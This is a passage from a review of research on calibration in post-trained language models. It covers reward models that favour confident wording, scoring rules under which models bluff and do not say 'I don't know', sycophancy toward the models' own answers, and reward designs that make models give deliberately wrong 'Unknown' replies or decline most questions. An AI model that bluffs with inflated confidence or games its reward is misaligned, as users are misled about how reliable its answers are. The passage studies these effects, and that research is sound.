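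Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense blame developers' priorities. They argue that developers train for what they measure, which is mostly accuracy, so they have no reason to notice when calibration gets worse.

### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether chat models favor their own answers. They put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. When the answer was in the assistant's turn, average confidence was higher by 16 points for P(True), 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for labels such as "very high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8 to 22 points.

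Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the user's answers, the average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on how the researchers asked. When they appeared as the model's own, the average was between 198% and 315%. The bias also appeared on math word problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options.

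Part of the gap may come from the wording, since the request for a percentage used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. Even so, the result counts against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, as a simple explanation of overconfidence. Sycophancy should raise a model's confidence in the user's answers, and the researchers found the opposite. They suggest moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking for its confidence, which requires no retraining. The experiment doesn't show that human feedback created the bias, because base models have no assistant's turn to compare.

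### How a slight preference becomes near-certainty

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for the cause in the reward models. They took answers from RewardBench, a test set of better and worse answers, and added a line to each with a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two answers were identical except for this line, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer the high one, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than without the scores.

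Reinforcement learning with such a reward model encourages a chatbot to state high confidence however good or bad its answers are. Leng and colleagues compared models before and after standard PPO training on six question sets. Accuracy generally rose, but ECE got worse and AUROC fell. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, models trained only by imitation gave confidence ratings across the scale, while those trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave ratings near the top.

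The comparisons used to train reward models rarely contain confidence scores, so raters probably never had to choose between "9 out of 10" and "2 out of 10". The reward models must have generalized from something else, perhaps a preference for confident wording, but the experiment does not show what.

Even a weak preference for assurance can have a large effect, because reinforcement learning amplifies it. Suppose that, on questions a model cannot answer, 60% of raters prefer a bluff to "I don't know". A reward model that learns this exactly scores the bluff ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.405 points, higher. Since RLHF aims to reweight answers by e^(r/β), the odds of bluffing then grow by a factor of

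e^(0.405/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

If the penalty setting β is 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The table shows what happens to a model that initially bluffs half the time.

| β | Factor | Bluffs if 60% of raters prefer bluffing | Bluffs if 60% of raters prefer "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.02 (InstructGPT's setting) | about 640 million | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

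This model reproduces the raters' split only at β = 1. At lower values, it almost always gives the kind of answer that a modest majority prefers, and the effect is just as strong when the majority prefers honesty. The outcome therefore depends on whether most real raters prefer honesty, which researchers have tested directly. These figures describe the theoretical optimum, and actual training may stop well before reaching it.

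Xiao and colleagues call a similar effect "preference collapse". After training on a pair of answers, a model typically favors the preferred one more strongly than people do. They argue that this carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer choice whether or not it is correct. Their main experiments measure the overconfidence and test ways to reduce it, but don't vary how strongly raters agree, so the proposed cause remains an inference.

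Concentrating probability in this way can even make a model's answers more accurate. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and each is right at that rate. If the model picks answers at random with these probabilities, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If training makes it always give the likelier answer, it is right 60% of the time, but it now gives that answer a probability of 100%, so the user can no longer tell from the probabilities that 40% of the answers are wrong. This doesn't explain the accuracy gains on MMLU, because the researchers always scored each model's most probable option.

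### Imitation compared with reward training

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, attribute overconfidence to the training objective. Imitation training, like pretraining, pushes a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its data. Reward training has no such target and keeps shifting probability toward whatever scores higher, even if the advantage is small. DPO compares only the relative probabilities of two answers, so it does not keep either probability realistic.

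The test used the post-trained version of Qwen3 4B and identical data from seven question sets. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which is related to PPO and scores several answers to the same prompt against one another.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After imitation | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
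| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The paper's abstract states that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but the only decline in the table is DPO's lower AUROC, and ECE improved under both methods. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same. Under GRPO, ECE fell about as much as accuracy rose, but under DPO, ECE fell by 4.6 points while accuracy rose by only 3.1.

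The experiment supports the narrower claim that imitation repaired calibration and reward training did not. It can't show how much reward training harms calibration, because the starting model had already been trained with GRPO. The experiment also used no human ratings. The theory predicts good calibration only when the training data represent the task, and they may not represent a new one.

This is compatible with Schulman's argument that imitation teaches a model to bluff, because the two claims concern different kinds of confidence. A model's token probabilities can be calibrated when its wording is not, as with the guessed birthdays. Imitation can therefore preserve the calibration of the token probabilities, which Xie and colleagues measured, while producing the bluffing that Schulman described.

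### How much of the damage comes from human feedback

A chat model differs from its base version in many ways. Developers typically combine imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and they often use text written by other models. The 13-point increase in ECE is the combined effect of all these changes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Zhu and colleagues named instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes, and neither requires human ratings.

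To separate the effects of the training stages, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B that were saved after each stage and released by the research institute Ai2. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE was 14.9% after imitation, 25.1% after DPO and 25.2% after a final round of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The base version of the closely related Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 9.5% on the same questions.

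In this family, preference training added about 10 points, and imitation training had probably already added some. The PPO comparisons by Leng and colleagues also isolate the effect of the reinforcement learning stage, in their case on stated confidence. Preference training seems to have an effect of its own, but it is smaller than the full difference between base and chat models.

Reward training that doesn't use human feedback can also cause overconfidence. The last stage of training made almost no difference to Ai2's model, but Ma and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on checkable math answers increased confidence and made existing overconfidence worse. The reward there came from correct answers, not from people's preference for confident prose, but rewarding correct answers doesn't train a model to indicate how likely it is to be right.

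### The evidence that models become less truthful

Overconfidence and falsehood are separate problems, and there is less evidence that human feedback causes falsehoods than that it causes overconfidence. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained three Pythia models and one Llama model, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, in which people compare pairs of replies written by a language model. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, using about 100,000 examples, and then applied PPO and DPO separately.

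On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the models and both methods. This appears to be a relative fall, since the matching figure for ethics, a 31% improvement, corresponds to a drop in the error rate from 56.8% to about 39%. If so, a model that had scored 40% would have dropped to 30%. Most of the decline came from the imitation stage, before PPO or DPO began.

This contradicts the results for InstructGPT, which gave true and informative answers to TruthfulQA questions far more often than GPT-3 did. The two studies' results differ even for imitation, which reduced false answers in OpenAI's experiment. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

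The training data are a likely cause. OpenAI's contractors wrote careful example answers, while Li and colleagues' models imitated replies that another language model wrote and that people preferred to an alternative. A preferred reply can still be unhelpful or false if the alternative was worse. In one conversation that Li and colleagues single out as harmful, a person asks for the best-selling candy in the United States, and the preferred reply is that there is a lot of candy. The models may also have learned from the data to agree with statements. After training, they agreed with more than 80% of a set of stereotyped statements, up from less than 40%, and most of that change also came from imitation.

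Model size is a weaker explanation. The main InstructGPT model was far larger, but reinforcement learning usually helped OpenAI's smaller versions on this test too.

The test format also affects the results. InstructGPT wrote its own answers and could avoid a falsehood by hedging or declining to answer. Li and colleagues' models had to pick one of four or five options without seeing any examples, so hedging or declining could not improve their scores. Their scores also depended on how well small models trained mainly for conversation could handle exam questions. The result shows that imitating preferred replies can make a small model worse at recognizing the truth, but not that PPO or DPO causes most of the decline.

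### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (April 2026), Sahoo tried to make a model miscalibrated by training Qwen3 8B with GRPO on prompts that contained a planted wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with that answer, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. Confident wording earned it up to 0.5 more. For comparison, Sahoo trained a second copy of the model to imitate 3,000 correct trivia answers.

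| Model | ECE on MMLU | 95% interval | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 | 0.060 |
| Correct trivia answers | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 | 0.037 |
| Reward for agreeing with errors | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 | 0.042 |

Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. The difference in calibration between the first and last models was 0.006, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and rescaling the probabilities lowered the expected calibration error of all three models. Sahoo notes that the model resisted the training. In two of three prompts sampled before training, it corrected the planted error.

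That resistance also suggests that the "base" model in this experiment had already had some post-training, so it may have been overconfident from the start. The test questions contained no planted answers, so the model could have learned to agree with users without changing how it answers an ordinary exam. A test of 1,000 questions would also miss a small effect. Even so, a reward designed to favor confident falsehoods left calibration almost unchanged after 750 training steps, which suggests that the effects of brief exposure to bad feedback do not always spread to other tasks.

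### Whether calibration is lost or only hidden

Some researchers reply that preference training distorts a model's confidence without erasing the information behind it. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported that their RLHF models looked badly calibrated but became fairly well calibrated on several tests after a simple temperature adjustment. The adjustment divides the model's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities, which raises the odds between any two answers to the power 1/T.

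This can exactly reverse the amplification in the bluffing example, where training turned even odds into odds of 58 to 1. With T = 10, the odds become 1.5 to 1, or 60%, which is the share of raters who preferred the bluff, not the chance that the bluff was true. A single temperature also applies to every question. If raters had no preference between two answers that the model gave 75% and 25%, training would leave those probabilities unchanged, but T = 10 would cut the 75% to 53%. Choosing a good T therefore requires questions that resemble the task and have known answers.

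Measurements by Xie and colleagues support the view that models' confidence still carries useful information after post-training. Across five post-trained open models, average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81, so confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, although average ECE ranged from 0.11 to 0.26. One of the models, GLM-4 9B, was well calibrated on all four classification tasks, with an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086.

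Distorted confidence levels still cause practical problems. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3 4B look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all the confidence values were close to zero or one. After the imitation training, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the retrained model gained 95% of the available improvement in accuracy while looking up documents for 58% of the questions.

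Xiao and colleagues also repaired calibration by fine-tuning. They trained four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three exam sets, along with the correct answers. They measured ECE on other questions from those sets and on ARC-Challenge, a different set of science questions.

| Model | Same exams: before | Same exams: temperature | Same exams: fine-tuned | Different exam: before | Different exam: temperature | Different exam: fine-tuned |
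|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning helped in every case on ARC-Challenge, a different exam, and the models' ratings as chatbots stayed roughly the same. Temperature adjustment carried over less reliably and hardly helped OLMo 2. But ARC-Challenge is still a multiple-choice exam, so it is a weak test of transfer to a new task.

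The repair also has a limit. Xiao and colleagues argue that a model can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy only up to a certain level of accuracy, and nobody knows how to calculate that level in advance. When they trained the Tulu model on the text of the questions as well as the answers, its accuracy on the same exams rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.09 instead of 0.02, even with an added penalty for miscalibration. On the different exam, it was no more accurate than the model with the simpler repair.

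Luo and colleagues use a method that doesn't require correct answers. They give the same questions to a chat model and a base model, and choose the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's. They use only questions on which both models pick the same option. When the models disagree, the base model's confidence in its own choice is a poor guide to whether the chat model is right, and including those questions makes the chat model underconfident.

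With Google's Gemma 3 12B as the base model, Luo and colleagues' method lowered GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%. A later method, *DiCal* (2026), lowered the ECE of a Llama 3.1 8B chat model on MMLU from 10.8% to 2.9%, while Luo and colleagues' method lowered it to 7.8%. These methods suit a new task better than the others because they require only unlabeled questions. But they copy the base model's confidence, so if the base model is miscalibrated on that task, they copy that too.

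Adjusting the temperature does not change the most probable answer, so the reader sees the same confident sentence as before. Developers can use the corrected probability to decide when the system should search or refer a question to a person, but users benefit only if the system acts on that probability or displays it.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking a chatbot for its confidence is easier for users than measuring its probabilities, and Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that it often worked better. They compared the percentage a model stated with the share of ten sampled answers that matched its most common answer. The table gives the ECE for each method. They describe their ECE as an average squared gap, so these figures can be compared with one another but not necessarily with those above.

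| Model | Trivia: sampled | Trivia: stated | Science: sampled | Science: stated | TruthfulQA: sampled | TruthfulQA: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
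| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

Stated confidence did better than sampled answers in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Asking for four possible answers, each with a probability, often helped further, and lowered GPT-4's figure on the science questions from 0.201 to 0.056. But the study compared the two signals only in models that had already been trained with human feedback. It therefore shows that stated confidence could be less distorted than sampled answers, but doesn't show whether the training had distorted stated confidence too.

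Later results are less favorable. Luo and colleagues found that stated confidence was worse calibrated than option probabilities in three of four chat models. In the 2026 experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the average ECE of stated percentages was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for post-trained models in the chat format. These figures are worse than what a user would experience, because they cover all four options. But they do show that post-training made stated confidence less reliable, an effect that Tian and colleagues did not test.

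Training can improve what a model states. Leng and colleagues corrected the reward with this formula, in which s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1:

new reward = reward + 2 × (reward − average reward) × (s − 0.5)

The reward on the right is the score for the answer without its confidence statement. If an answer scores 1 point above the recent average, stating 90% adds 0.8 points. If it scores 1 point below, stating 90% subtracts 0.8 points and stating 10% adds 0.8. This method reduced ECE without a clear loss of accuracy. A second method, which retrains the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones, cut the ECE of a Llama 3 8B model on math problems by 6.4 points. Neither method uses known correct answers, so the model learns to predict how the reward model will score its answers. If raters often miss errors, the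 model's stated confidence will reflect their mistakes.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a different approach, imitation training on confidence before reinforcement learning. In one case, this lowered the final ECE on math problems from 29% to 9%. But the imitation step alone made the model worse at ranking its answers on unfamiliar datasets, where AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

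Recent commercial models can also state high confidence on an unusual task where they do no better than chance. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short exam answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Three of the models, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 and the older GPT-4o, scored at or near the one-third expected from guessing, but their average stated confidence was between 73% and 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, but its average stated confidence was only 67%. In five of the six models, more confident answers were no more likely to be correct, and in some they were less likely. Lee used only three texts, chosen because their style does not fit the writers' ages, and had no versions of the models from before post-training, so the experiment can't show whether human feedback caused the mismatch.

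## The view that the scoring rule matters more than who gives the feedback

Kalai and colleagues attribute the confident errors that survive post-training to how answers are scored. In their account, a model learns to bluff whenever a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", whether people or programs grade it. If so, human feedback could reduce bluffing under one scoring rule and encourage it under another, which would help explain why the evidence on human feedback conflicts.

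### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving that answer earns on average

p − L × (1 − p)

This is better than the 0 points for declining only if p is above L/(1 + L).

| Penalty L | Answer only above | Average score for a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% | 0.6 |
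| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer on an ordinary exam but decline when a wrong answer loses 3 points. Kang and colleagues give +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. This is equivalent to a penalty L of 1.5 when a right answer earns 1 point, so their threshold is 60%. A grader can also leave errors unpunished and give partial credit for declining. A credit of 0.75 sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3.

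When a benchmark scores only accuracy, declining to answer is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards in 2025 and found that nearly all give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which language models rate replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations might get 5 or 6.

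They argue that these scores shape models because developers use them to choose training data, methods and finished systems. They don't measure this influence, but they use SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to illustrate how accuracy can favor the less reliable model.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with L = 0 | Score with L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.206 | −0.562 |
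| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.160 | −0.048 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer o4-mini, which gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini scores much higher, although both models would have done better by declining every question. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy doesn't mean it knew less, because when the prompt said that only right answers would earn credit, it answered almost every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

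### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. They tested whether this would give developers a reason to adopt a simple consistency check, in which a model answers the same question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, the model gives the first answer. Otherwise, it declines to answer. They ran four leading models on all of SimpleQA in February 2026. Each cell below shows the average score without the check and then with it.

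| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

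With L = 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The figures for GPT-5 therefore imply that the check cut its wrong answers from 44% of the questions to 14%. The check also cut accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. Once the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero.

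Stating the rule explains only part of the result. With L = 1, the check helped whether or not the prompt mentioned the penalty, so the penalty alone was enough to reverse the incentive. With L = 0, the researchers changed the check itself by telling the model never to decline, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The effect of stating the rule is clearer in the scores without the check. With L = 1, stating it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

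The models still guessed too often. When the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the check. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

No model in this experiment was trained with the new scoring rule, so the results show which behavior the rule favors but not what training on it would produce. Kalai and colleagues note that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. Their three categories of right, wrong and declined also leave no place for a hedge such as "I would guess".

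### Training on answers that a program can check

Many developers now train models on questions with checkable answers, typically giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This rule again measures only accuracy, so by the incentive argument, models should bluff even though no person rates their answers. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B this way on math problems. The table gives averages over five sets of competition-style problems. The overconfidence row covers only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy.

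| | Token probability: before | Token probability: after | Stated confidence: before | Stated confidence: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

The model became more overconfident as measured by token probability, although its ECE improved because it got more problems right. Its stated confidence became less inflated, which the argument doesn't predict. But the AUROC for stated confidence fell almost to 0.5, so the percentages the model wrote hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

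### Rewards for an accurate percentage

A reward can also depend on how sure the model says it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, kept the point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier score of the stated confidence q. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

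p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.36 − 0.16, or 0.20. The second term penalizes both overstated and understated confidence. The first term grows with the chance of being right, so the model can't gain by choosing a worse answer and accurately reporting low confidence in it.

They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that each require combining facts from two paragraphs. In two-thirds of the examples, they removed one or both paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed.

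| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

A model that is right 63% of the time but always states nearly 100% confidence would have an ECE of about 0.37, which matches the middle row. Asking the model in that row to analyze its uncertainty before stating a percentage lowered its ECE only to 0.34. The improvement therefore came mainly from the reward, not from the extra reasoning.

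Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, connect this reward to Kalai and colleagues' penalties. If a model faces the same question under every possible threshold and states 60%, the scorer counts this as an answer wherever the threshold is below 60% and as "I don't know" everywhere else. Adding up the points, with a weight of 2(1 − t) on each threshold t, gives exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. A calibrated percentage therefore determines whether the model answers at each level of stakes.

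If the Brier term counts double, a calibrated answer earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving such answers to hard questions. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier term, the same is true when p is below about 65%. Tan and colleagues observed this behavior in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table gives its accuracy on their version of the paragraph questions.

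| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers and Brier term | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers and doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers and logarithmic term | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier term only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the doubled term, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Some models trained with such rewards ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The doubled term did no visible harm on one set of math problems but reduced accuracy to almost nothing on another. Among the rewards that don't favor giving up, the one given only for right answers left models the most overconfident.

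Even the safe version can reduce accuracy in practice. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, its accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% under the plain reward. Across all five sets, accuracy was only about 1 point lower, and ECE fell from 0.372 to 0.139. Damani and colleagues' proof concerns the best possible outcome of training, while Ma and colleagues studied the steps that lead there. They argue that in an overconfident model, a step that makes right answers more likely also tends to raise confidence, even though calibration requires lowering it. They instead reward the answer and the confidence statement separately, each through its own part of the text, which gave 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128.

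### Preference training aimed at facts

These rewards assume short answers that are either right or wrong. For longer texts, researchers had already tried changing what preference training favors. In a different 2023 paper from the one on stated confidence, Tian and colleagues built preference pairs that favored the more factual text and trained on them with DPO. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *FLAME* that this work did not examine how such training affects a model's ability to follow instructions.

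They began with biographies written by Llama 2 7B and compared two ways of choosing the preferred text. One used the model's own biographies and preferred those with a larger share of true claims. The other preferred biographies the model wrote using retrieved documents.

| Model | True claims | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.1% | 22.0 |
| DPO towards its own more factual biographies | 41.6% | 20.7 |
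| DPO towards biographies written with documents | 23.5% | 34.9 |

The biographies written with documents were 55.4% true, yet training the model to prefer them made it much less truthful. Lin, Gao and colleagues suggest that these texts contained facts the model didn't know, which is the problem Schulman saw in imitation. This result limits the claim that scoring is what matters, because both sets of preferences favored truer text but only one of them helped. They differed in where the preferred text came from.

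In the main experiment, with Llama 2 70B, the ordinary preferences came from the model's own ratings of how well answers followed instructions. The factual preferences came from a program that split each answer into claims and checked them against retrieved documents. Neither involved human raters. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons each model won against the model trained only on the ordinary preferences.

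| Preference training | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share true | Win rate on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Instructions only | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| Facts only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| Both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| Both, after factual imitation | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

Ordinary preference training added about 12 claims to each biography, and only 30% of them were true. The incentive argument would predict this for a reward that favors detail and doesn't penalize errors, even with no people involved. For the last row, the researchers also changed the earlier imitation stage, so that the model learned factual topics from its own pretrained answers instead of human ones.

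When a model is rewarded for the share of its claims that are true, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if that claim is more likely to be true than the current share. If 8 of 10 claims are true, adding one with a 70% chance of being true lowers the expected share from 80% to 79%. On its own, this reward favors very short answers, so it has to be balanced against a reward for helpfulness. Even the best model in the table had a smaller share of true claims than the pretrained model given five examples, which reached 53.1% by writing shorter biographies.

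Later researchers have extended calibration rewards to longer text. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues in which the model states its confidence in every sentence, and a logarithmic rule grades that confidence against a judgment of whether the sentence is true.

### Rewards for declining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of the scoring rule more directly, on short answers. It compares two rewards for training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B that differ only in the score for declining to answer. Both give +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but the two-way reward treats "I don't know" as wrong, while the three-way reward gives it 0. The paper also includes an RLHF model for comparison. The table gives averages over four question sets, which the models answered without access to documents.

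| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: declined | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 21.8% | 62.5% | 15.7% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

RLHF and the two-way reward both left the models wrong on well over half the questions. Changing the score for declining from −1 to 0 cut Llama's wrong answers by about two-thirds and lowered its accuracy by 6 points. This is good evidence that the scoring rule has a large effect, but weaker evidence that the source of feedback has little effect, because no model in the comparison learned from people who applied the three-way score.

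Wei and colleagues also tried other scores for declining to answer. On CRAG, a set of factual questions, Llama's behavior followed the threshold closely when it had retrieved documents available.

| Score for declining | Answer only above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
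| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They recommend a score of 0 for declining, which gave the best result on their measure of truthfulness, right answers minus wrong ones. But that measure also gives 0 for declining. If it gave half a point, the model in the bottom row would lead, 51.6 to 49.2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moderate rewards for declining can cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

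The same three-way reward can also make a model decline to answer far more often. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. After training, the model declined 83% of them, and its accuracy fell by about half.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
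| Reward for right answers only | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% | −26.0 |
| Three-way reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

They trace the problem to a step in GRPO that divides each answer's advantage over its group by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose a model gives eight answers, six wrong and two "I don't know". Declining is reinforced just as strongly whether it scored 0 or −0.9, because it beats a wrong answer either way. Early in training, such groups far outnumber those that could teach the model to answer instead of declining. If the model then declines every time, all the scores in a group are equal and the model stops learning.

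KARL, their remedy, rewards declining only if none of the sampled answers is right. If even one is right, it penalizes declining as much as an error. The first stage of training uses the plain reward for half the data, to build up accuracy before the model learns to decline. Using the plain reward for all the data in that stage failed for a reason Goldberg had anticipated. The model stopped producing "I don't know", so later rewards had nothing to reinforce.

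KARL is more accurate partly because its reward allows more guessing. If a model has a 10% chance of being right on each attempt, 57% of groups of eight attempts will include a right answer, and in those groups the reward will discourage declining. In the table, KARL has the better score only if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.75 points. With a larger penalty, the model that declined 83% of the questions does better, so whether it was too cautious depends on the size of the penalty. The outcome also depends on details of training. Wei and colleagues trained a Qwen model on CRAG with the same three scores, and it got 23.5% of Natural Questions right and 25.0% wrong.

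### Unknown answers and unknown stakes

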